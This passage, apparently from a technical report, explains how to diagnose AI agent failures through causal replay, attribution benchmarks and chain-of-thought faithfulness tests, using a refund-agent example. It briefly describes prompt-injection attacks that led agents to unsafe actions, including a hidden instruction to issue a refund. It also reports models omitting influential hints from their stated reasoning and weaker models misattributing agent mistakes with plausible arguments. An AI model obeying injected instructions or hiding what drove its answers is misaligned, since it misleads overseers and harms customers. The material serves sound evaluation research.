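It is often easier to make the variation harmless than to remove it. The retailer could let the model identify the product and its condition, then use ordinary code to look up the current rule and calculate two thirds of 480 euros. The model might still misjudge the condition, but rounding differences could no longer change the calculation. A developer who needs exact repetition would have to run an open model herself or find a provider that guarantees identical outputs.

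### Repeatable systems can still surprise

A repeatable system gives the same answer to the same input, but its answers to new inputs can still be hard to predict. Suppose the retailer removes every source of variation from its agent, so that the same message always gets the same result. One customer writes, "I'd like to return an opened camera," and the agent refunds 320 euros. Another asks, "Can I send back a camera I've unpacked?" Because of her wording, the search retrieves last year's policy, and the agent refunds 480 euros.

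The retailer would learn no more from running one of these requests 1,000 times than from running it once. Greedy decoding can even hide a risk that sampling would reveal. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of choosing `escalate_case` at temperature 1.0. Repeated sampling would soon show this, but greedy decoding would choose `lookup_order` every time and give no sign that a slightly different request might lead the agent to choose `escalate_case`.

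Repeatability is more useful for diagnosis than for forecasting, because it lets an engineer rule out the arithmetic as the cause when a corrected policy changes the refund. To forecast next month's overpayments, the retailer would need to test many different requests, worded the way customers write them.

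## Replaying a run to find the step that caused the outcome

To test whether last year's policy caused the overpayment, an engineer can restore the run to the search step, replace that policy with the current one and continue the run from there. She also needs to replay the run with the old policy, because the refund might change even without the swap. Replaying takes far more work than reading the transcript, but from the transcript alone she can only identify steps to test.

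### What a transcript cannot settle

The transcript of the camera refund lists a search, an order query, a calculation and a check, followed by the overpayment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a list can't show whether a step caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They cite an earlier analysis of 150 runs, which found that agents often failed to verify their work in successful runs too. A missing check therefore does little to explain an overpayment if most correct refunds also lack one.

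Counting across many transcripts has the same weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 public benchmark runs in which an attack had led an agent to act unsafely. The malicious text had reached the agent in a reply from an online service in 84.9 per cent of these runs, but service replies also carried the attack in 84.6 per cent of the tasks. The high share therefore does not show that such replies are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for local files (95 per cent interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data could not show which was riskier.

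*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call issued the refund, but the model had decided to do so one step earlier. To find the step that caused the outcome, an investigator has to intervene on each step and see whether the outcome changes.

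### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's program treats a run as a structural causal model, in which a stated mechanism produces each variable from earlier variables and chance. The text the agent has seen determines the probabilities of its next action, the tool returns a result, and a scoring rule at the end gives an outcome between 0 and 1. The investigator changes one variable by hand and lets the mechanisms produce everything after it.

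| Intervention | What the investigator does | Example from the camera refund |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Lets the model choose again, with nothing else changed | Repeat the calculation |
| Force an action | Imposes a different action | Make the agent search for this year's rules |
| Force an observation | Replaces a tool's result | Return the current policy |
| Edit the context | Changes what the agent has seen so far | Delete a sentence from the customer's message |
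| Change the model | Uses another model from this step on | Give the calculation to a larger model |

A single rerun proves little because the model samples its tokens. The program therefore reruns the agent many times from each step and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. Its main test resamples the model's choice at a step to measure how much the outcome depended on the original choice.

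Rerunning the agent from one step also repeats every later step. Suppose the search returns last year's policy half the time and nothing else affects the refund. If the investigator resamples the agent's greeting, which comes before the search, the search runs again. Half the reruns then produce the correct refund, so the greeting looks as important as the search.

Shah deals with this by choosing the point of commitment, which is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example it is the search, because every rerun from a later step overpays. One drawback is that the chosen step can depend on the number of reruns. If resampling the payment prevented the overpayment in one run in a hundred, ten reruns would probably miss this and the rule would select the search, while a thousand would detect it and the rule would select the payment.

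### Sharing responsibility between steps

Testing steps one at a time also goes wrong when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose the retailer adds a second model call to review each calculation, so an overpayment goes out only if the search returns the wrong policy and the reviewer misses it. Suppose also that the search and the review each go wrong 30 per cent of the time when the agent repeats them. The chance of another overpayment depends on which steps the investigator keeps unchanged from the failed run.

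| Steps kept as they were | Chance of an overpayment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Search only | 0.30 |
| Review only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Repeating only the search lowers the chance from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Repeating only the review has the same effect. The two effects add up to 1.4, but repeating both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this double counting. To calculate it, we add the steps back one at a time in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Adding the search first raises the chance of an overpayment from 0.09 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21. Adding it after the review raises the chance from 0.30 to 1, a contribution of 0.70. The search and the review each average 0.455, and together they add up to 0.91.

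On a synthetic model with the same total, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for a third step that had no effect. A 20-step run has over a million possible combinations of steps to keep, so the program samples random orders instead of trying them all. The precision of the estimates depends on the number of reruns.

### A chain small enough to solve by hand

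Shah's single-step test still mixes a step's influence with the effects of later chance events. Mahale separates the two in his four-step chain, which the refund agent can illustrate.

| Step | Choice | How the agent makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Greeting | Coin toss, with no influence on the outcome |
| 1 | Retrieval: last year's policy (1) or the current one (0) | Coin toss |
| 2 | Wording of an internal note | Coin toss, with no influence on the outcome |
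| 3 | Payment: full refund (1) or two thirds (0) | Follows the retrieved policy with probability q, otherwise does the opposite |

The outcome y measures how much went wrong:

y = w × a1 + (1 − w) × a3

Here a1 is the retrieval and a3 is the payment. The weight w is the part of the outcome that depends directly on the retrieval, for example because the agent quotes the policy in its letter to the customer. Mahale sets q = 0.9 and w = 0.5. The software decides whether the payment follows the policy by drawing a random number u3 between 0 and 1 and comparing it with 0.9.

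In the run under investigation, the agent retrieved last year's policy, drew 0.770 and paid in full, so a1 and a3 are both 1 and y = 1. An investigator can now measure four effects of each step:

```
marginal = average y (redo the step, new random numbers afterwards)      − original y
shared   = average y (redo the step, original random numbers afterwards) − original y
direct   = average y (redo the step, original actions afterwards)        − original y
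mediated = shared − direct
```

With shared randomness, later steps can still change their actions in response to the new choice, but their random draws stay the same. The direct effect is measured without letting later steps respond, so the mediated effect is the influence that passes through them.

| Step | Marginal | Shared randomness | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
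| 1. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2. Note | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Payment | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Rerunning the retrieval returns each policy half the time. With the original draw of 0.770, the payment follows whichever policy the agent finds, so y is 1 or 0 and averages 0.5, which is 0.5 below the original outcome. If the investigator holds the payment at the full amount, y is 1 or 0.5 and averages 0.75, which gives a direct effect of −0.25. The other −0.25 comes from the change in payment.

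The greeting's marginal effect is also −0.50, because redoing the greeting with new random numbers also reruns the retrieval. Mahale proves that the greeting and the retrieval have equal marginal effects on every run of this chain, as do the note and the payment. So no effect-size threshold could separate the harmless steps from the influential ones, and more reruns wouldn't help. With shared randomness, the greeting and the note have an effect of exactly zero, because the retrieval and the payment come out as before.

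The direct effect here assumes that the agent reads the current policy and still pays in full, which happens only one time in ten. Mahale advises treating the mediated effect as a bound rather than a precise estimate when the forced actions are this unlikely.

### A zero effect from a step that matters

Under shared randomness, an inert step always has zero effect, but so can a step whose effects cancel out. Suppose u3 had been 0.95, so that the payment did the opposite of what the retrieved policy said. Retrieving last year's policy would then make the letter wrong and the payment right, while retrieving the current policy would do the reverse. Since y is 0.5 either way, redoing the retrieval doesn't change y, even though the retrieval's direct effect has a size of 0.25.

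This happens in about one run in ten. Mahale ran his estimator on 300 simulated runs, 18 of which had a draw of 0.9 or more, and in all 18 the retrieval's effect was zero to within rounding. The cancellation is exact only if the two halves of the outcome have equal weight. With w = 0.6, the shared-randomness effect would be 0.1 and the direct effect 0.3, so an investigator could still underrate the retrieval. She can use the stored random numbers (R5 in Mahale's specification) to check whether the payment went against the policy.

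Resampling can also show zero effect because the model makes the same choice every time, as it does under repeatable greedy decoding. When Mahale set q to 1, the payment always followed the retrieval, and all its measured effects were zero although it still determined half the outcome. He recommends reporting how often resampling changed the action. If it never did, the investigator has not measured the step's influence and should force a different action.

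### Why two rules gave different answers

These values explain why the two rules that Mahale compared selected different steps in 52 of 60 runs. The payment comes last and always has some effect, so Shah's rule always selected it. Mahale's alternative selects the step with the largest effect under shared randomness, which is the retrieval whenever the payment follows the policy. In the other eight runs, both rules selected the payment, so it must have gone against the policy, because it has the larger effect only in that case.

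The rules would differ less often in a chain where the payment rarely followed the retrieval, so 52 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often they would differ on real agents. The retailer could avoid choosing a rule by publishing the effects of both steps.

The share of a step's effect that passes through later steps, calculated as the mediated effect divided by the total effect, is not a useful summary when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. For example, a retrieved document might support a refund while also prompting a later check to raise a warning. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the share is 133 per cent. He excludes such cases from the ratio and reports how many there were.

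### Keeping the same luck when the text changes

The chain needs only one random number per decision, but a language model uses at least one for every token. When the investigator changes a step, the later context and token probabilities change too, so the original random number may select a different token. Coupling links the token choices in the original run and the replay so that they agree as often as possible, while each still follows its own probabilities.

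The limit on agreement depends on the total variation distance between the original probabilities p and the new ones p′:

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − p′_i|

No method can make the choices agree with a probability above 1 − TV. Suppose the original run and the replay have these probabilities:

| Next token | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| escalate_case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ask_clarify | 0.3 | 0.1 |

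The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the choices can agree at most 80 per cent of the time. With ordinary sampling, using the same random number in both runs makes them agree only 60 per cent of the time. The probability of `escalate_case` is 0.5 in both runs, but its segment runs from 0.2 to 0.7 in the original and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the replay. A draw of 0.3 therefore selects `escalate_case` in the original and `lookup_order` in the replay.

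Maximal coupling reaches the limit on how often the replayed token can match the original. The software keeps the original token if its probability has not fallen. If the probability has fallen, the software sometimes keeps the token and otherwise picks from the tokens whose probability has risen. For example, the probability of `ask_clarify` fell from 0.3 to 0.1, so the software keeps it one time in three. The software needs the original probabilities, which it can take from the record or recompute by running the original context through the model again.

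Another method gives each token a random number u_i and selects the token with the lowest value of −ln(u_i)/p_i. The replay needs the same random numbers but not the original probabilities. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, show that the original and replayed choices then agree with a probability of at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). In the example, this lower bound is 67 per cent, and their exact formula gives 72 per cent.

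*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this approach, known as Gumbel-max sampling, to work out what a model would have written in other circumstances. If the model originally chose token A over token B when their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, and the new circumstances raise A's probability to 0.7, the replay is certain to choose A again.

The choice of method matters a great deal with a realistic vocabulary. In Mahale's simulations at a distance of 0.18, maximal coupling always gave 82 per cent agreement. Reusing one random number with ordinary sampling gave between 0.4 and 63 per cent, depending on the size of the vocabulary and how evenly the probability was spread. Even with maximal coupling, longer texts are less likely to match in full. If the distance is 0.01 at every token, the chance that 100 tokens all match is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

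### Tools that must not run again

Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools to avoid repeating real payments. For real tools, Mahale's R8 requires each tool to declare its side effects, which it divides into four classes. These classes might apply to a retailer as follows.

| Class | Example | Treatment in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: has no side effects | Check that a refund does not exceed the price | Run it again |
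| Idempotent: repeating the call changes nothing further | Mark an order as returned | Run it on a copy of the database |
| Reversible: someone can undo the effect | Book a courier collection | Use a test account, or cancel the booking |
| Unsafe | Pay a refund | Refuse, and record the refusal |

The experiment can still work if the payment is refused. The investigator can use the amount the agent asked the tool to pay as the outcome and stop the run at that request.

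A replay can also return a tool's recorded result instead of calling the tool again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that reuses some recorded steps and runs others with new code, so engineers can test a fix against a past incident. In one of its six examples, a tool had refunded an amount based on the order number. The test reused the recorded model call and ran a corrected tool, which blocked the payment. In all six cases, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code, though the models were simulated. The paper recommends running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no harm.

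Recorded results are safe to use only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. For example, a replayed agent might try to pay 320 euros when the record only has a result for paying 480. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore requires an explicit rule for calls that have no match. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) is stricter and allows a recorded result to be used only if the request's content and its position in the run both match. Chawla and Koul's program checks how often the agent reaches each step but can miss a change in the order of the steps.

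### Restoring the outside world

The replay also has to start from the same database, documents and clock as the original run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a simulated back office for a retailer where this is possible. The software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each tool's output matches the original, byte for byte. It then substitutes a corrected action and lets the same agent finish the task.

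Success after a correction might still be luck, since the agent could have recovered by itself on a second attempt. Canale and Soulis therefore run a placebo, in which the software restores the same step and repeats the agent's original action. With five continuations of each kind, the effect of the correction is:

effect = (successes after the correction ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5)

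If the agent succeeds four times after the correction and once after the placebo, the correction gets credit for 60 percentage points, not 80.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) uses a looser test. A model proposes three corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This shows that the run could have been repaired at that step, but not that the step caused the failure. Replacing the camera calculation with "320 euros" would fix the refund, although the calculation was correct under the policy used. In three of their four benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues also predicted the outcome of the correction instead of rerunning the agent.

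### Measuring whether the replay is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every claim based on replay to come with a replay certificate, which gives the measured rate at which restored runs match the original when nothing is altered. They show why in an experiment that used a scripted agent instead of a language model. The agent's tools failed at random, either 5 or 20 per cent of the time, and the researchers saved a snapshot at 24 points. They restored each snapshot into five new processes with the same seed as the live run. All the snapshots had identical hashes, and the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in nine cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

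The snapshots did not include the position in the random number stream. The live run had already used some of its numbers, while the restored copies started again at the beginning, so all five differed from the live run in the same way. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, every copy matched the live run. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking the final result, which was the same in every case because the agent retried each tool until it worked.

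Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that whether a replay matches the original run depends on which results are compared. They replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and final score. When they reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from superficial details in the printed output, such as expiry times in login messages. When they compared only database changes and final score, 66 matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

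A replay can pass all these checks and still go wrong later. Liu and Lu gave the same additional instructions to two replays of one run, both of which had passed. When asked for a password reset, both replays gave the same reply but wrote different data, because their random generators were at different positions. In another test, logging out invalidated a login token that was still in use in one replay but not in the other, so the next attempt to edit a playlist failed in the first replay and succeeded in the second.

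The certificate an investigator needs depends on the effect she wants to estimate. For the marginal effect, restored runs must produce each outcome as often as live runs do, but individual runs can differ. If she wants to estimate an effect using shared randomness, each restored run must match the live run exactly, which requires batch-invariant arithmetic as well as the same random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four model calls through a hosted service with the same seed, and none gave the same answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave the same answer. A retailer that rents its model may therefore be able to estimate only marginal effects.

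The unaltered replays also set the smallest effect worth reporting. If the refund changes in three of every hundred unaltered replays, Mahale would not accept a difference of two percentage points as evidence that a step affected the refund.

### How well the methods have worked so far

Shah and Mahale validated their estimators only on synthetic models in which they had planted the true causes. This is a sensible first test, since an estimator that fails it is useless, but a real run has more steps, and its choices are far more complicated than coin tosses. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight are the ones that affect the outcome, but he could not run it because he had no access to a live regulated system.

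*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) used shared randomness with real language models for a related purpose, training search agents by working out which decisions deserved credit for a correct answer. Each token's random numbers depended on its turn, line and position, so an extra word in one line did not change the random numbers in the next. The paper compared its estimates for 1,036 decisions by a small model with reference values based on 128 reruns each. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, its method misclassified helpful decisions as harmful, or the reverse, in 6.9 per cent of cases, compared with 21.7 per cent for an existing method that used independent random numbers.

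That is encouraging, but training needs estimates that are right on average, whereas a refund dispute depends on the estimate for one run. The agents also made at most eight searches of a fixed collection of documents, which are much easier to replay than searches of a retailer's live database. A retailer could test these methods on its own agent by loading last year's policy into a test copy, generating some overpayments and checking whether the replays identify the search as the cause.

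## How accurately failures can be diagnosed

Replaying a failed run takes a lot of work, and some runs can't be replayed. A quicker option is to have a person or a language model read the record and name the step at fault. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how often models name the right step, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers define that step.

### Reading the transcript

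Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Software assembled the teams in 126 runs, and people designed them in the other 58. In each run, people marked the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that in the benchmark's original results, 25.5 per cent of decisive steps were correctly identified for the software-assembled teams and 8.8 per cent for the teams designed by people.

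Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the 126 runs. The best, GPT-5.5, named the marked step in 45.2 per cent of them, compared with 11.9 per cent expected from random choice. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 per cent.

Some of the misses may occur because the benchmark's transcripts contain what the agents wrote but not what they were responding to. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21 per cent of the 184 failures from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, which includes each step's full input, the tool logs, the system's configuration and the software needed to run it again. The table shows how often a model named the right component and the right step.

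| What the model had | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Inputs and outputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record, including configuration | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

The model also had the correct answer to each task. Without it, step accuracy with the full record fell to 26 per cent.

Rerunning steps helped in only about seven of the 220 runs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method changed the input to a suspected step and then observed only three more steps. This is one likely reason for the low number, since three steps may be too few to show whether the change would have made the task succeed.

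Experts don't always agree on the step either. Before discussing the difficult cases, TraceElephant's annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Who&When and TraceElephant also define the component at fault differently. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, TraceElephant attributes the failure to that component. For example, if a second model call had reviewed the camera refund, TraceElephant would attribute the failure to that reviewer, while Who&When would attribute it to the search that returned last year's policy.

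### Planting the error

Researchers can avoid arguments about the right label by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only errors that make the run fail. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error.

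However, the way an error is planted can reveal where it is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs with planted errors, all by an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56 and 59 per cent of the faulty steps. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found all of them, although it classified each step without using any earlier ones. In 310 of the runs, the injection also stopped the agent's written reasoning at the faulty step, so someone could find the error by looking for the last step with written reasoning.

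Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without this training lost at most nine points, so their scores, though lower, are better evidence that they can diagnose failures.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted errors and natural failures by agents. A word classifier found 66 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 and 55 per cent respectively. The two groups covered different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a retailer that tests a diagnostic tool only on overpayments it caused deliberately could choose the wrong tool.

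### Always blaming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always picks the last step of a failed run as the one where it went wrong, without any analysis of the run. On three sets of failures from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, the rule was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time and beat every other method they tested.

Canale and Soulis present these figures as a finding about existing benchmarks in general, but they apply only to those three sets. On Who&When, always naming the last step is correct for 12 per cent of runs by the hand-designed teams. For the other group, the best rule of this kind is to always name the first step, which is correct for 16 per cent of runs.

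The last-step rule works so well on τ-bench because most failures there are omissions, in which the agent stops too early. No single step ruined the task, so by convention the label goes on the step where the agent stopped, usually the last. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for a point of no return, the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one, and on failures of this kind the last-step rule did little better than chance. In the camera case, the point of no return is the payment, because the old policy did no damage until the money left the account.

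They recommend subtracting what a reader could score without reading:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based only on position

GPT-5.5's result on Who&When is a lift of about 29 points. The original result of 8.8 per cent for the hand-designed teams is a negative lift, since always naming the last step would have scored higher.

### Sorting failures into types

Engineers also read transcripts to learn which kinds of failure are common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes several such studies. One, called MAST, identified 14 types of failure across more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems. Another examined 120 runs by single agents and found that the agents repeated actions in loops and failed to use what their tools returned. A third covered about 10,000 runs and found that a poorly specified plan was worse than no plan.

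These lists help in deciding what to monitor, but a label can imply more than the transcript supports. In HORIZON, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, a model sorted the failures among more than 3,100 runs into seven types, including "History Error Accumulation". That label implies that earlier errors caused the failure, but HORIZON never tested this by resuming a run with those errors removed. Changing the system gives stronger evidence. MAST tried two design changes, which brought gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent.

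### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, tests a diagnosis by rerunning part of the failed run with a correction, so it needs no label for the faulty step. A model reads the whole run, is told that it failed but not why, and names one step and a replacement action for it. The score, called causal repair, is the agent's success rate in five continuations with the replacement action minus its success rate in five placebo continuations with the original action. The diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent, because the software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action.

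Many of the tasks resemble the refund agent's work. In one type, the agent must compensate a customer for late deliveries by finding the current policy among outdated ones and deducting earlier refunds. A program checks the final refunds to the cent. Canale and Soulis kept only systematic failures, which the agent usually repeated on fresh attempts and rarely recovered from after a restart. This left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each.

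Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 scored highest at +51.3 points (95 per cent interval 40 to 63) and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model to use. Reasoning effort may matter more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4 when it reasoned for longer, which would have placed it fourth.

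The placebo is an important comparison because 27.7 per cent of continuations succeeded without any diagnosis when the software restarted runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action.

Five of the failures remained unrepaired in every continuation by every model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot fix.

In a test of the last-step shortcut, GPT-6.1 Sol had to act at the final step of every run, and its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. The remaining 28 points are unsurprising, because some runs lacked only one action at the end. When models chose the last step themselves, 90 per cent of the continuations succeeded.

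One 44-step run shows how much the exact choice matters. The agent issued a series of refunds and then sent the customer an email that failed the check.

| Step replaced | New action | Models choosing it | Successes out of 5 | Placebo successes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 | 1 |

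The model that chose step 42 made the outcome worse. Without intervention at that point, the agent would have completed the task three times out of five.

These results come from one simulated company, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. A trial with a stronger agent produced no failures systematic enough to use, so nobody knows whether diagnosis works as well on stronger agents' mistakes.

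### A repair may leave the cause in place

Canale and Soulis stress that an effective repair does not have to correct the original mistake. In their example, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A model can repair this run by making the agent read the policy or by changing the refund amount, and both repairs count as valid in the score.

In the camera case, correcting the payment would settle this customer's refund, but the search could still return last year's policy for the next customer. Correcting the search would fix the source of the error, but the agent would then have to calculate and pay the refund correctly by itself.

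Choosing the same faulty step as most other models is therefore a different skill from repairing the failure. If Canale and Soulis had scored each model on how often it agreed with most of the others, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth.

### Methods that need no labelled steps

Labelling individual steps takes expert time, but a program can often detect whether a whole run failed, so several methods try to rely only on that result. *AgenTracer* generates labels by replaying runs and planting faults, then uses them to train a small model. On Who&When, this model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18 per cent.

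Bonagiri and colleagues built CausalFlow to test corrections at each step, and it repaired 555 of 1,299 failures. They did not test placebo corrections, so some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. On programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41 per cent of failures. Asking a model to revise its whole answer changed more of the code but repaired 80 per cent, so an engineer who only wants working code may not need a diagnosis.

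Other methods learn what normal steps look like. The one in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains on successful runs, then flags unusual steps in a failed run for a language model to judge. But the most unusual step is often a consequence of the mistake. If an agent gives a tool the wrong argument, the error messages and retries that follow stand out more than the argument itself.

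Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, deal with this by passing suspicion backwards. A small open model reads the failed run, and their method, SOAP, scores each step by how far the model's activations depart from patterns common in other failed runs. It then adjusts the score:

new score = own score + γ × weighted average of later steps' scores

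The weights reflect how much of the model's attention went to this step when it processed each later one, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. In this invented example, γ is 0.5. When the model processes the payment, 90 per cent of its attention goes to the search and 10 per cent to the greeting. When it processes the search, all of its attention goes to the greeting.

| Step | Own score | Average from later steps | New score |
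|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Search | 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Payment | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |

The payment looked most suspicious at first, but the search overtakes it because the payment relied on it.

Using a nine-billion-parameter model, SOAP found 48 per cent of the marked steps for Who&When's software-assembled teams and 34 per cent for its hand-designed teams. A method trained only on successful runs found 17 and 10 per cent respectively. SOAP's 48 per cent is close to GPT-5.5's result, but it comes from only half of the runs. On one part of TraceElephant, a prompting method that used GPT-4o did better than SOAP, with 28 per cent against 23.

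Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose SOAP's settings using the marked steps in a fifth of the runs, so the method still relies on some labels. The attention weights also show how one model processed the transcript, which may differ from what influenced the agent when it acted.

### When to act without a replay

A model's diagnosis is safe to act on when someone can confirm it from the record and the proposed change would be right even if the diagnosis were wrong. If a model attributes a retailer's overpaid refund to last year's policy, an employee can check which version the search returned. The retailer should remove an outdated policy from the search whether or not it caused the overpayment.

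Teams can also reasonably use a diagnosis to decide who investigates first. TraceElephant's results suggest that a model with the full record will name the right component about two times in three, and a wrong guess wastes only some of an engineer's time.

To go further, the retailer could ask several models which step caused the failure and see whether they agree. In ReplayRCA, corrections at the step that most other models chose scored +48.1, compared with +30.5 at other steps. Asking one model twice gives limited reassurance, since GPT-6 Luna chose the same step both times in only 74 per cent of the failures. Agreement is a good way to choose which step to replay first, but it isn't strong enough evidence to skip the replay.

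The choice of model matters most for judging whether the agent was at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models that sort benchmark failures into mistakes by the agent and defects in the task. GPT-5.2 Codex came close to human agreement when it could run code in a sandbox. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to defects in the task, and gave plausible arguments for doing so.

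The retailer should replay the run before it blames a supplier or an employee, or changes how the agent handles payments. If it can't, it should record the diagnosis as a suspicion and try the change on test requests before using it for customers' payments.

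## Tracing an output to the model's reasoning, internal parts and training data

Replay can trace an overpayment to a single model call, but it does not show why the model produced that output. Suppose the retailer has deleted last year's policy, and a second customer returns an opened camera that also cost 480 euros. She mentions that a shop assistant promised her a full refund. The search returns the current policy, yet the model calculates a refund of 480 euros instead of 320. The model's written reasoning is that the camera seems faulty and that faulty goods qualify for a full refund.

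An engineer who wants to know where the 480 came from can test the written reasoning, examine what happened inside the network, or look for the training data that led the model to answer this way.

### Planting a hint

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it correctly describes the factors that led to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four conditions:

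- **Causal relevance:** each step matters. If an engineer can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the reasoning, and the model did not simply justify an answer it had reached in some other way.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards, such as logic or law. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

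Some failures are visible in the text. A model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 two lines later without comment. But if the shop assistant's promise influenced the refund and the model left it out, the reasoning would look perfectly coherent. Researchers test for such omissions by planting an influence themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
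2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B.
3. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer to B.
4. They count how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

faithfulness rate = cases that acknowledge the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, the kind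 most like the customer's remark.

These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the opinion hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, barely above chance. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

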